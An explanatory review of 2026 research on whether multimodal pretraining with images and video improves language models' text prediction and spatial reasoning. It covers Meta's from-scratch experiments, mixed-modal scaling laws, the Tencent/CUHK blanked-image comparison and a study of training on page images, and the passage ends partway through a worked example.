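Undisclosed training mainly affects the study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, which relied on commercial models. A newer model with vision may also be larger and have been trained on more text and more human feedback. Its closer agreement with people on visual dimensions is associated with visual training, but any of these other differences could have contributed. The improvement appeared on visual dimensions in particular, which is some evidence that images helped, since a generally better model should improve on the other dimensions too.

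### Whether scarce data explains the positive results

Data scarcity explains the results of Zhuang and colleagues well, because they varied the amount of data directly and the advantage of training on images disappeared as the amount grew. But it doesn't explain every gain. *Language with Vision* (2022) reports that visual grounding improved both word embeddings trained on small collections of text and embeddings from models that had already had much more training. Most of its tests used people's judgments of how similar words are, which depend less on context than ordinary language use does.

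The gains from vokens did not shrink with more text. The smaller BERT, trained on 111 million tokens, gained 1.2 points, while the larger one, trained on about 2.9 billion, gained 2.7. This is only weak evidence that a visual benefit persists with more data, because the models also differed in size and the voken labels may have carried knowledge from text.

For colors and shapes, the total amount of text may matter less than how often it states the relevant facts. BERT was trained on billions of words and still did poorly on the colors of common objects. But its larger version scored 0.490 against the smaller version's 0.353, though neither was trained on images. Text-only models in 2026 are thousands of times larger and are trained on far more text, so the gap that Alper and colleagues measured in 2023 may not persist.

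## Adding visual data to pretraining from scratch: Meta's experiments of 2026

Most of the comparisons up to 2025 used small models, or models trained on different text. Two papers from Meta in 2026 report larger experiments. Researchers trained every model from scratch, so they could hold the amount of text fixed while adding visual data. Both papers examine whether text and images in one model help each other or compete for its weights. An earlier group at Meta had tried to answer this question with a formula.

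### Competition and synergy

In 2023, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran more than 250 training experiments for *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, using models of 8 million to 30 billion weights. They started with a standard formula for the loss of a model trained on one kind of data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to many training runs. For a model that gets half its tokens from each of two kinds of data, i and j, Aghajanyan and colleagues averaged the two separate losses and added an adjustment:

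L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] / 2 − C + A_ij / N^α_ij + B_ij / (D_i + D_j)^β_ij

C is the maximum reduction in loss from information the two kinds of data share. The last two terms are the loss added by learning both in one model, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. The combination is synergistic if C is larger than this added loss, and the two kinds of data compete if C is smaller. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where C equals the added loss the competition barrier.

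Suppose C is 0.15. In a small model where the penalty is 0.20, the loss is 0.05 higher than the average for two separate models. In a larger model where the penalty is 0.11, the loss is 0.04 lower than the average.

The formula put the barrier for speech and text at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This is a good test of the formula, but they ran it only for speech and text, not for images and text.

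The formula also averages the loss over both kinds of data, so a combined model can show synergy without improving on text. Suppose separate models have losses of 2.60 on text and 3.20 on speech, an average of 2.90. A combined model with losses of 2.64 on text and 3.08 on speech averages 2.86, which counts as synergy even though its text loss is worse.

Another limitation is that C is a constant for each pair. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that the benefit also depends on how much of the data consists of matched pairs, such as a photograph with its own caption. In one of their tests, a picture and a recording each contain a digit, and the model has to give the last digit of the sum. If the picture contains a 7 and the recording a 5, the answer is 2, and neither input alone helps the model predict it. Only matched pairs reduced the loss on this task, and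 only after training had included about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 presentations of pairs, counting repeats.

Other digits in the test required only one of the inputs. When Ma and Narayanan supplied just that input, models trained on a larger share of pairs did no better. The models were small classifiers, not language models, so the result only suggests that what a model learns from matched pairs might not show up in a text-only evaluation.

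### The same text, with and without visual data

Tong and colleagues tested the effect on language directly in March 2026. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens from DCLM, a large collection of web text. Three other models received the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. All four used about 1.5 billion weights per token. The multimodal ones learned to generate images by flow matching.

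The first mixture added raw video, sampled at one frame per second, without written descriptions. The second added captioned web images from MetaCLIP. The third combined video, captioned images and video labeled with actions. Tong and colleagues then measured perplexity on unseen DCLM text and on Notes, an internal Meta collection that is less like the training text.

| Data added to the text | Perplexity on DCLM | Perplexity on Notes |
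|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Slightly better than text alone | Worse than text alone, but the best of the three |
| Video, captioned images and actions | Slightly worse than text alone | Worse than text alone |
| Captioned images | Worst of the three | Worst of the three |

All the models trained on the same amount of web text, but the multimodal models trained on twice as many tokens in total. The experiment therefore shows that adding video did little harm to language performance, but not that video was a better use of the extra computation than more text would have been.

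All three mixtures did worse than text alone on the unfamiliar text in Notes. This weakens the case for video, because a model that had learned something general about the world from video should have done at least somewhat better on unfamiliar text too. Tong and colleagues describe the result as a possible minor trade-off in generalization and expect it to shrink with more training.

Even video without words might have given the models some information about language, because they received each frame through SigLIP 2, which had learned from text as well as images. Tong and colleagues tested other ways of representing images, including raw pixels and encoders trained without text. Text perplexity was similar in every case, and lowest by a small margin with raw pixels. SigLIP 2's training on text is therefore unlikely to explain the text results.

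The gain from video was small, and in other experiments from the same paper, visual data improved text perplexity in some cases and worsened it in others. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of images from the photo agency Shutterstock. Adding images to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on DCLM and slightly worsened it on Notes. They also compared models at equal computing budgets. At the largest budget, a standard multimodal model did better on DCLM than a text-only model, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6. With a different architecture, called mixture of experts, the multimodal model did worse, with 12.3 against 12.0.

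These effects were small even though Tong and colleagues' models, unlike Amariucai and Warstadt's, clearly acquired visual abilities. After the same fine-tuning, a model pretrained on the full mixture answered questions about images better than one pretrained on text. In robot navigation, adding 50 billion tokens of raw video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved route planning more than doubling the navigation data did.

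### The wording of the captions

Adding video alone did not worsen perplexity on DCLM, but adding captioned images did, so Tong and colleagues suspected the captions. A caption such as "The girl holds a kite" is shorter and more descriptive than most web text. A model that learns to predict millions of captions may adjust to their style and become slightly worse at predicting ordinary prose.

To measure the difference in wording, Meta's researchers took 100,000 text samples from DCLM and from each of three sets of captions. They used an embedding model to turn each sample into a vector, averaged the vectors for each collection, and calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the averages.

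| Captions | Distance from DCLM |
|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, original web captions | 0.196 |
| Shutterstock | 0.215 |
| MetaCLIP, rewritten by a model | 0.286 |

Training on the two more distant sets of captions led to worse text perplexity, especially on Notes. The rewritten captions are the most useful comparison because the text results got worse even though the images were the same as with the original captions. In an earlier experiment by Keh and colleagues, by contrast, text scores improved with rewritten captions.

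This is reasonable evidence that wording matters, but not that it accounts for the whole effect. Three distances are too few to establish a relationship, and averaging a collection into one vector loses most of the variety within it. Training a model on the same captions without the images would be a more direct test.

### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), published in August by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, examines each direction separately. The researchers distinguished between predicting text, describing images and generating images. They gave a model 50 billion tokens for one of these tasks, then added between 12.5 and 200 billion tokens for another.

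Adding text improved the results on every group of visual tests, and more text generally helped more. Adding image descriptions to a fixed amount of text slightly worsened perplexity and results on written tests, which the researchers attribute mostly to the wording of the captions. Adding image generation changed results slightly in both directions, with no clear trend.

The tests probably explain part of this asymmetry. To answer a written question about a photograph, a model must understand the question, and without the added text it would have to learn language from captions alone. A model can predict most web text without having seen a photograph. But text also reduced the loss for generating images without a written prompt, which is harder to explain this way. The researchers suggest that language may capture some of the structure of the world that images also reflect, citing the Platonic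 Representation Hypothesis in support.

Another of their experiments partly tests the caption explanation. They trained nine models on a trillion tokens each, always with half the tokens for text, and varied how the other half was divided between describing and generating images. Text perplexity was 16.05 when 5% of all tokens were for describing images and 16.03 when 45% were. If learning to write captions made ordinary text prediction much worse, the second figure should be noticeably higher. But the generation examples also came with captions, so the models differed more in how often they had to write captions than in how often they read them.

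### Images with almost no content

The researchers also tested whether the effect on language depends on what the images contain. They trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, mostly without captions, and compared them with a model trained on the same amount of text alone. The simplest images were solid-colored squares, and others included patterns, random noise, pictures of printed text, video frames and natural photographs.

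| Images added to the text | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colors | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural images | +0.075 |

The images with almost no content improved text prediction the most. A plain red image contains no objects, shapes or events, and without a caption it doesn't connect the color to the word "red". The model's improvement at predicting web text therefore did not come from knowledge of the visible world.

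A drop in text perplexity after training on images therefore does not by itself show that a model has acquired visual knowledge. Tong and colleagues found a slight improvement with raw video. Their model may have learned something from the video that helped with text, but the improvement could also have come from an effect unrelated to the video's content. A rise in perplexity is equally ambiguous, because a model could learn useful things from photographs and still lose more from having to fit both images and text into the same weights.

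*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* explains the pattern as a balance between synergy and competition, much like the 2023 formula. Training on both text and images helps overall when the images are simple, because they take up little of the model's capacity, and hurts overall when they are complex and take up more. This fits the results but doesn't show where the benefit comes from. The researchers also trained a model that processed the images but left the image loss out of training. Its results were close to those for text alone, so the benefit seems to come from training on the image loss rather than from the extra tokens in the sequence. Perhaps an easy additional task makes updates to the shared weights more stable, but the experiment doesn't test this.

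"Complexity" is also a loose term here. Random noise counts as simple because it has no structure to learn, although its exact values are impossible to predict. The researchers acknowledge that their ordering of the images is only a general trend.

The same experiment in reverse gives a similar result. The researchers kept natural images fixed and varied the text. Real web text helped image generation, but artificial text made of single letters repeated a few times helped more. It lowered the loss by 0.0168 for images generated without a prompt. Repeated letters contain no information about the world, so this weakens the suggestion that text improves image generation by supplying such information. (It has less bearing on the tests of visual knowledge, where a model needs real language to answer.)

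The smaller changes are hard to judge because the researchers used the same random seed for every run and so did not measure how much the results vary by chance. As a rough guide, perplexity across their nine models with equal amounts of text ranged from 15.98 to 16.06, a spread of 0.08, with no clear pattern. Those runs were ten times as long, so the comparison is imperfect. The increases of 0.052 for video and 0.075 for natural images fall within that spread, while the drops for solid colors and noise are more than twice as large.

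### Separate layers for text and images

In each layer of these networks, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. In an ordinary model, text and images pass through the same feed-forward networks. By default, the models in both Meta papers instead had two in each layer, one for text and one for images, while text and images still shared attention. This raised the total number of weights from 1.5 to 2.3 billion, but the model still used only 1.5 billion to process each token.

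Tong and colleagues found that this change alone reduced text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and slightly improved image generation. That is a much larger difference than any they found between training with and without video.

The August paper used solid-color images to find out which parts of the network should be separate.

| Arrangement | Change in text perplexity compared with text alone |
|---|---|
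| Everything shared | +0.272 |
| Separate feed-forward networks | −0.211 |
| Separate feed-forward networks and attention | −0.045 |
| Everything separate | About 0 |

The same images made language performance worse or better depending on which weights they shared with text. When text and images share all the weights, even plain colored squares interfere with text. Using separate feed-forward networks for text and images removes most of this interference, while the benefit from images depends on shared attention. If all the weights are separate, images can't affect text, so the result is the same as training on text alone.

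Using separate feed-forward networks also limits what the main experiments can show. When such a model trains on an image without a caption, the image loss can change only shared parts such as attention, not the feed-forward network that processes text. This protects language learning from interference by images, but may also prevent it from benefiting from them. Experiments with fully shared weights would let images and text influence each other more, and would probably show more competition between them.

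The result also depends on how images enter the model. When the researchers repeated the solid-color test with raw pixels instead of SigLIP features, perplexity fell by 0.266. With one encoder for understanding images and another for generating them, it fell by only 0.024.

A mixture of experts takes the separation further. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model learns which to use for each token. Tong and colleagues built a version with 256 experts per layer, 16 of them active at a time. It reduced text perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 with the same computation per token, though it had far more weights in total. Nobody assigned the experts to text or images in advance, but most came to specialize in text. Experts used for both were more common in the later layers.

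### Two results for video

In the March experiment, adding raw video slightly improved perplexity on DCLM, but in the August experiment, adding video made perplexity slightly worse. Both experiments kept the amount of text fixed and used models of the same size with separate feed-forward networks, so something else must explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is the amount of training data. Tong and colleagues used 520 billion tokens each of text and video, while the August researchers used 50 billion of each. According to the 2023 formula, learning two kinds of data in one model hurts performance less as the amount of data grows, so a small loss at 50 billion tokens could become a small gain at 520 billion. Neither group tested this by training on the same video at both sizes.

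The videos also differed. Those used in March came from YouTube and collections of short clips of human actions, while those used in August came from a set of instructional clips with text, sampled at eight frames per clip. The two text-only baselines have similar designs, but the August one was trained on less than a tenth as much text, so it had more left to learn from text and may have been easier to disturb.

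The choice of text for measuring perplexity may also matter. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* generally reports an average over DCLM and C4, another collection of web text, which the models had not trained on. Tong and colleagues found that visual data had a worse effect on unfamiliar text, so including C4 could turn a slight improvement in perplexity into a slight worsening.

However, the papers also disagree where their budgets overlap. In March, adding Shutterstock images to between 25 and 100 billion tokens of text slightly lowered perplexity on DCLM, whereas in August, adding Shutterstock images to 50 billion tokens of text raised perplexity by 0.075. The amount of data can't explain this difference, but the choice of test, differences in how the models learned to generate images, or chance could. The safest reading of the two papers is that natural images and video have almost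 no effect on text perplexity, and that whether they raise or lower it depends on details of the experiment.

### Adding images later

The August study also varied when training on images began. In its largest comparison, two mixture-of-experts models trained on 2 trillion tokens and the same total amount of visual data. One received images from the start, and the other only in the last 40% of training. The early model had a lower text perplexity (11.97 against 12.25) and scored about a point higher on written tests. This agrees with the Kimi Team's finding, though again the comparison did not include a model trained without images.

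Adding images later in training also changed how the models used them. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the weaker the output of its image layers and the less it attended to an image when describing it. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and think these models rely more on what they learned from language. If so, results from adapted models like LLaVA may understate what training on images can contribute.

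### Removing a concept from one task

Perplexity doesn't show which visual facts a model has learned or whether it can use them in another task. To test this, researchers in the August study generated about a million scenes by computer, containing simple objects such as a red cube or a yellow triangle. They trained the models to generate each scene from a description, describe it, and answer questions about it.

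A program placed every object, so the researchers knew exactly what each scene contained and could remove a concept from one task while keeping it in another. For example, they removed every example with a yellow object from image generation but left yellow objects in the descriptions and questions, then asked the model to generate a yellow triangle. If it succeeded, it must have learned about yellow from the other tasks.

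For each concept, they compared this model with one trained on the concept in every task and one never trained on it. They tested the models with 100 prompts or questions per concept and used a separate vision-language model to judge the generated images.

| Concept | From understanding to generating | From generating to understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Color | No | No |
| Shape | No | No |
| Spatial relation | Partly | No |
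| Size | Partly | No |
| Number of objects | Partly | Slightly |

A model that had described and answered questions about yellow objects was no better at generating them than one that had never seen yellow. But a model that had learned about objects in front of and to the left of others could sometimes generate that arrangement without being trained to generate it.

The models had still learned something despite these failures. The researchers next trained the models briefly on the missing colors and shapes and tracked how quickly they improved. Models that had already generated a color or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never seen it. Over this period, their accuracy was 0.133 to 0.273 higher on average. Practice answering questions gave almost no advantage in learning to generate colors and only a small one in learning to generate shapes.

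A model can thus learn what yellow looks like from generating images and still be unable to answer "yellow" to a question. This may be partly because the researchers had removed every question with that answer, so the model had no practice in giving it. After a little practice, its earlier experience of generating images became useful.

These results show that a model can have visual knowledge that a test doesn't detect until further training connects it to words. A text-only evaluation could also miss such knowledge. But these tests all involved pictures, and the scenes were far simpler than photographs, so the results don't show how visual experience affects answers to purely written questions.

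## Replacing the images with blanks: a controlled test from October 2026

In two papers, researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used purely written questions to test models trained with images. In July 2026 they added documents containing images to a fixed amount of text. In October they kept those documents but blanked out the images. Both papers use the models described earlier that have no vision encoder. These models learn to predict only text because a loss mask excludes the image patches.

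### Adding documents that contain images

For *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text. They trained four versions of each size, one on the text alone and the others with an extra 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens came from captioned web images and from documents that mix text and pictures.

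General language ability hardly changed. The largest text-only model, with 3 billion active weights, averaged 44.77 on 16 written benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and common sense. The three versions with multimodal data averaged 45.50, 45.21 and 46.03.

One of the 16 benchmarks, SpatialEval, showed a larger difference. Its questions are about mazes represented in text and the positions of objects on a map described in words.

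| Active weights | Text only | With 75 billion multimodal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.24 | 27.94 |
| 128 million | 27.89 | 30.17 |
| 340 million | 26.40 | 32.39 |
| 590 million | 29.87 | 38.93 |
| 874 million | 32.65 | 33.07 |
| 3 billion | 35.95 | 41.43 |

The advantage was 9.1 points at 590 million weights and 0.4 at 874 million, although Wu and colleagues describe it as growing with model size. The largest text-only model's score fell from 40.28 to 35.95 over the last tenth of its training, so the final gap depends partly on when training stopped.

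They also used fitted curves to estimate how efficiently the models learned to predict plain text. With 75 billion multimodal tokens in the mixture, a model needed about 10% less computation on text to match the loss of a text-only model, but about 17% more computation in total. The added documents therefore helped with text prediction, though less than using the same computation on more text would have.

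These results don't isolate the effect of the images, because the text in the added captions and web pages also describes where things are. The models with the most multimodal data also trained on 30% more tokens. Either difference could have improved the spatial scores. Wu and colleagues changed their abstract accordingly. They first wrote that training on both kinds of data "induces positive cross-modal transfer", but a later version says only that it "is associated with" better spatial reasoning.

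### The same words without the pictures

In the October paper, *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues trained two models at each of the six sizes, using 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens for every model. Both models in a pair received the same captions and documents, but only one received the real image patches. The other received padding, a single fixed vector repeated at every image position.

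In the kite example, these models would divide the photograph into 49 patches. The image model would receive 49 different vectors, followed by the caption "The girl holds a kite". The padding model would receive 49 copies of one vector, followed by the same caption. The number of copies still roughly indicates the picture's size, but not what it showed.

The two models also had the same architecture and training settings, and were trained on the same text in the same order. This avoids the main problem with many comparisons up to 2025, in which the vision-trained models had been trained on different text. Researchers also don't have to choose between giving a text-only model less text and giving it less training, because the padding model gets as much of both as the image model.

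### The loss gap

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of removing the images as a relative difference in loss:

gap = (L_padding − L_image) / L_image

A positive gap means the images reduced the loss. In the invented example from the beginning, the loss for the kite caption was 11.51 without the picture and 8.05 with it, a gap of 43%. Real gaps are much smaller, because much of the text around web images can be predicted from the other words.

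The gap on plain text was almost zero. Across model sizes and amounts of training, it ranged from −0.095% to +0.128%, with a mean of −0.006%. The largest gap would change a perplexity of 10 to about 10.03.

The images also made little difference to the best way to divide computation between a larger model and more data. By one estimate, a developer with ten times the computation for plain text should make the model about 4.5 times larger when training with images and 4.4 times larger when training with padding. A second method gave 3.8 times for both.

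On the text that accompanied images, the gap was clearly positive and grew with training. It rose from 3.35% to 8.09% as the computation spent on multimodal data increased 24-fold. These figures compare the two models at whichever size gave the image model its lowest loss. The fitted relationship is

gap ∝ C^0.256

where C is the computation, estimated as six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens. Each doubling of C raises the gap by about 19%, for example from 5% to 6%. Two other ways of choosing the model size gave an exponent of 0.254. A separate fit suggests that doubling the data increases the gap somewhat more than doubling the model's size does.

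Part of the increase comes from dividing by a loss that falls during training. But the loss would have to fall by more than half to explain the whole increase, and on plain text the fitted loss falls by less than half over a 24-fold increase in computation. So the image models were probably getting better at using the pictures.

The image model has the picture available when it predicts the caption, so it should do better even if nothing it learns carries over to other text. The growing gap on captions is therefore not evidence that images improve a model's language. The gap on plain text measures that carryover, and it stayed near zero. Similarly, in the August study from Meta, a model that processed images without training on an image loss had text results close to those for text alone.

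### Written questions about space

An improvement in spatial reasoning could fail to show up in average loss, so Wu and colleagues also tested both sets of models on 15 text-only spatial benchmarks in six groups. The models saw five worked examples before each question and wrote out their reasoning before answering. The scores are averages over four attempts at each question.

| Active weights | Padding | Images | Difference |
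|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 15.10 | 15.41 | +0.31 |
| 128 million | 20.66 | 24.28 | +3.62 |
| 340 million | 25.03 | 25.01 | −0.02 |
| 590 million | 26.97 | 28.13 | +1.16 |
| 874 million | 29.05 | 30.27 | +1.22 |
| 3 billion | 39.87 | 44.25 | +4.38 |

The image models did better at five of the six sizes. If images made no difference and each result were a coin toss, five or more wins out of six would happen about 11% of the time. The advantage didn't grow steadily with size, although the largest pair had the largest gap.

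Model size affected scores far more than images did. The largest padding model scored almost 25 points higher than the smallest, though neither received any visual content. Most of the spatial ability that these tests measure must therefore be learnable from text, including text that describes or accompanies pictures.

For the largest pair, the difference also depended on the type of task. The last column below shows the average difference over 13 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training.

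| Task group | Padding, final | Images, final | Final difference | Average difference during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 41.2 | 44.0 | +2.8 | About 0 |
| Localization | 33.5 | 40.0 | +6.5 | +2.9 |
| Navigation | 42.0 | 44.6 | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| Geometry | 44.0 | 48.1 | +4.1 | About 0 |
| Physical commonsense | 57.5 | 61.2 | +3.7 | About 0 |
| Symbolic planning | 21.0 | 27.6 | +6.6 | +5.2 |

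Localization questions ask which object is where in a described scene. Navigation means following or finding a route, and symbolic planning means arranging objects through a series of moves. Wu and colleagues point out that all three require a model to track an arrangement, sometimes while it changes. In the other groups, a model may get further with stated rules or general knowledge. This explanation of the pattern is plausible, but they offer it after seeing the results and acknowledge that the groups overlap.

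A few benchmarks account for much of the difference. In localization, the image model scored 54.9 on questions about colored objects, compared with 39.6 for the padding model, but led by less than 3 points on each of the other two benchmarks. In geometry, the image model led by 10 points at identifying shapes from SVG code and trailed by 2 points on problems about lengths, angles and areas.

### A Blocksworld problem

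The symbolic planning group contains one benchmark, Blocksworld. The model has to write a series of actions that builds a tower from separate blocks. It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top.

Suppose blocks a, b and c are on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. A correct plan is:

| Action | Arrangement afterward |
|---|---|
| Pick up b | a and c on the table, b in the hand |
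| Stack b on c | b on c, a on the table |
| Pick up a | b on c, a in the hand |
| Stack a on b | a on b, b on c |

A model that follows the order in which the goal is written would stack a on b first, and then couldn't pick up b because a is on top of it. To avoid this, the model has to work out that it must build the tower from the bottom, and keep track of which blocks are covered after each move. The whole plan counts as wrong if it contains an illegal action or leaves any part of the goal unmet.

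In one example from Wu and colleagues, the models have to stack ten blocks in the order i, d, c, e, g, h, j, k, a, f from top to bottom. The largest image model put a on f, k on a and so on up to i, completing the tower in 18 legal actions. The largest padding model also began by putting a on f, but then added i and d and stopped. Its six actions were legal but achieved only one of the nine required relations. The largest image model solved this problem in all four attempts, while the padding model and all the smaller image models failed every time.

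Across all 491 problems, the largest image model succeeded in 27.6% of attempts and the padding model in 21.0%. The image model's lead was larger on the easier problems. With three or four blocks, it succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with about 50% for the padding model. With five to twelve blocks, the success rates were 16.6% and 13.0%.

The two models also failed in different ways. The table shows how their 1,964 attempts ended.

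| Outcome | Padding | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 413 | 542 |
| All actions legal, goal not reached | 1,121 | 523 |
| Action broke a rule, such as picking up a covered block | 427 | 882 |
| Cut off at the length limit | 0 | 14 |
| Unreadable instruction or unknown block | 3 | 3 |

Among legal plans that failed, 73% of the padding model's were shorter than the shortest possible solution, compared with 44% of the image model's. Wu and colleagues suggest that the image model organizes the target arrangement or the sequence of actions better but still has trouble executing the plan. However, the image model also broke the rules twice as often, whereas a model that had learned to track blocks more accurately might be expected to break them less often. Longer plans offer more chances for an illegal move, which could explain some of this. Perhaps the image model was mainly less likely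 to stop early, which would help in Blocksworld even without a better understanding of space.

Correct answers on the other benchmarks can also hide mistakes. Wu and colleagues read the reasoning that all 12 models gave for eight problems. Of the 27 answers marked correct, only 13 followed from consistent reasoning, and nine rested on serious errors. In one problem, the largest image model had to follow five moves between named objects. It took a wrong turn and lost track of the objects but still named the right destination. This is less likely on Blocksworld, where a plan has to work when carried out.

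### How much the results vary

Wu and colleagues trained each model only once. A second pair with different random starting weights might have produced a larger gap, a smaller one or none. They acknowledge that the fitted curves for the loss gap can't show which would happen, despite matching the data closely, because every point comes from the same few runs.

The checkpoints of the largest pair give some idea of how unstable the spatial scores are. The image model led by an average of 1.9 points over the 13 checkpoints, less than half its final lead of 4.4. At three checkpoints in the middle of training, the padding model was level or very slightly ahead. Between the last two checkpoints, over the final 8% of training, the image model's average score rose by 5.6 points, more than its final lead.

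Scores on individual benchmarks varied even more. The padding model scored 10.6% on Blocksworld at 275 billion tokens, 5.9% at 300 billion and 21.0% at 325 billion, and the image model led by 0.3, 16.0 and 6.6 points at those checkpoints. The image model was ahead at 12 of the 13 checkpoints, however, so its advantage on Blocksworld doesn't depend on a lucky final score. Its advantage in geometry might, because the padding model was still ahead at identifying shapes from code at 300 billion tokens, by 48.7 to 42.0, and the image model then gained almost 29 points.

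Successive checkpoints come from the same run, so they can't replace a second run. But based on them, an advantage of about 2 points in overall spatial reasoning is a more cautious estimate for this pair than the 4.4 points at the end.

The largest model is also small by current standards, with about a tenth of Kimi K2.5's active weights. Zhuang and colleagues found that text-only models caught up as the amount of text grew. The new results show no such trend up to 3 billion active weights, but the padding models were still improving quickly at that size and might catch up at larger sizes.

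### Whether the padding itself does harm

Training on captions without their images may have harmed the padding models as well as depriving them of visual information. When only blanks come before the caption "The girl holds a kite", the model has no basis for predicting a girl or a kite, but training still penalizes it for failing to. Over billions of such tokens, this might waste some of the model's capacity, make its updates noisier, or teach it to name details that the context doesn't support. The image model can find many of these details in the picture, so it would avoid much of this harm. Part of its lead would then come from damage to the padding model rather than from anything it had learned about space. The October experiment doesn't test this conjecture.

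Both models had the same loss on plain text, which is evidence against widespread damage. The text-only models from July are a further check because they never had to guess captions, and they can be compared directly on general language tests. The July models with 75 billion multimodal tokens and the October image models have the same scores on these tests apart from rounding, so they are almost certainly the same models. The table shows averages for the 15 benchmarks in both papers, calculated from individual scores where necessary.

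| Active weights | Text only | Padding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.38 | 21.96 | 21.95 |
| 128 million | 24.77 | 24.25 | 24.34 |
| 340 million | 30.70 | 29.25 | 30.03 |
| 590 million | 33.88 | 34.36 | 34.00 |
| 874 million | 37.60 | 36.64 | 36.96 |
| 3 billion | 45.36 | 45.75 | 46.33 |

On average, the padding models scored 0.4 points below the text-only models, and the image models 0.2 points below. Text-only training gave the best result at four of the six sizes. Any general harm from guessing captions is slight, and about half as large in the image models. The captions themselves could be lowering scores slightly, which would agree with *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, which found that adding image descriptions to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered language scores.

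The two biggest October models differed more on some tests than on average. The image model scored 4.3 points higher than the padding model on questions about social situations but 4.2 points lower on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. Each model had only one run, so either difference could be due to chance.

The text-only models can't serve as a third comparison on the spatial tests, where one would matter most, because the testing method changed between July and October. In July, Wu and colleagues gave the models one example and, on multiple-choice questions, counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. In October, they gave five examples and had the models write out their reasoning. This change lowered the image model with 590 million active weights from 38.9 on the maze and map questions to an average of 25.5.

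The leads on those questions are still weak evidence that training on blanks did not seriously damage spatial reasoning. The largest image model led the text-only model by 5.5 points in July and the padding model by 2.9 points in October. Serious damage should have made the lead over the padding model the larger of the two, but the difference in testing could easily have changed either figure.

Running the July text-only models through the October tests would be a much better check and require no new training. If they scored about the same as the padding models, damage from the blanks would be unlikely to explain the gap. If they matched the image models, the images might only have made up for the difficulty of learning from captions without them.

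### Related evidence

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the October experiment or a reply to it. A separate study, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), searches multimodal models for internal structure that they use to answer written spatial questions. It removes one direction from a model's internal vectors and compares the effect on written tasks that call for spatial imagery with the effect on written tasks that involve manipulating symbols. If the model gets worse only at the spatial tasks, it was probably using that direction to represent space.

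Removing a single direction had this selective effect in two models that also generate images, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. Comparisons with the underlying language models suggest that multimodal training sometimes introduces such a structure and sometimes strengthens an existing one. This makes it more plausible that training on images can change how a model answers written questions, a mechanism Wu and colleagues leave open. But multimodal training normally adds new text along with the pictures, so a comparison with the original language model can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text the way the padding experiment does.

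## Learning from pictures of pages instead of their text

Training on ordinary web images gave Wu and colleagues' models a small advantage on some spatial questions and almost none in predicting text. Images of pages from scientific papers are different because they show mostly writing. In July 2026, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether language models learn more from these images than from text that software extracts from the same pages. They report that the images worked better, even on written questions without images.

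They continued training each of four existing models, including versions of Qwen and Llama, on scientific PDFs.

### The same documents in two forms

For the text version, the researchers converted the PDFs to text with MinerU2.5, which produced about 80 billion tokens. For the page version, they turned the same PDFs into images, divided these into patches and threw away the blank ones, which left about 20 billion visual tokens.

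The text version was trained on 180 billion tokens in total and the page version on 120 billion. Each total included about 100 billion tokens of other text, so about five sixths of the page version's training was still ordinary text with the usual next-token loss.

On average, one visual token replaced four text tokens. In Qwen3.5, each visual token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, which may contain a few small words, part of an equation or a corner of a graph.

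Matching the documents instead of the number of tokens is reasonable, since the question is which form of a document is more useful. Under these budgets, the page version's advantage can't come from more training. But the training settings reported for Qwen3.5 don't fit the budgets. At 12,000 steps with 1,024 sequences of 32,768 tokens each, they come to about 403 billion text tokens. The models may have gone through some of the data more than once, but either way it is hard to tell exactly how much text each version read.

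### Predicting the next patch by comparison

A frozen vision network turns each patch into a vector of features. The researchers order these vectors from left to right and top to bottom, and the language model has to predict each vector from the ones before it. This is roughly the order in which a person would read a single-column page, but on a two-column page it runs straight across both columns, so the next patch often doesn't continue the sentence.

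The Shanghai researchers used a contrastive loss instead of image codes or flow matching. This loss treats the patches in the same training batch as candidates, and the model's prediction has to match the true next patch better than it matches the others.

The algorithm first measures the cosine similarity between the prediction û and each candidate u_j, then divides it by a small number τ, called the temperature:

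s_j = cos(û, u_j) / τ

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the true patch:

L_visual = −log [exp(s_true) / Σ_j exp(s_j)]

The researchers set τ to 0.07. In the invented example below, there are only three candidates.

| Candidate | Cosine similarity | Divided by 0.07 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next patch | 0.80 | 11.43 | 0.798 |
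| Another patch from the same page | 0.70 | 10.00 | 0.191 |
| Patch from a different page | 0.50 | 7.14 | 0.011 |

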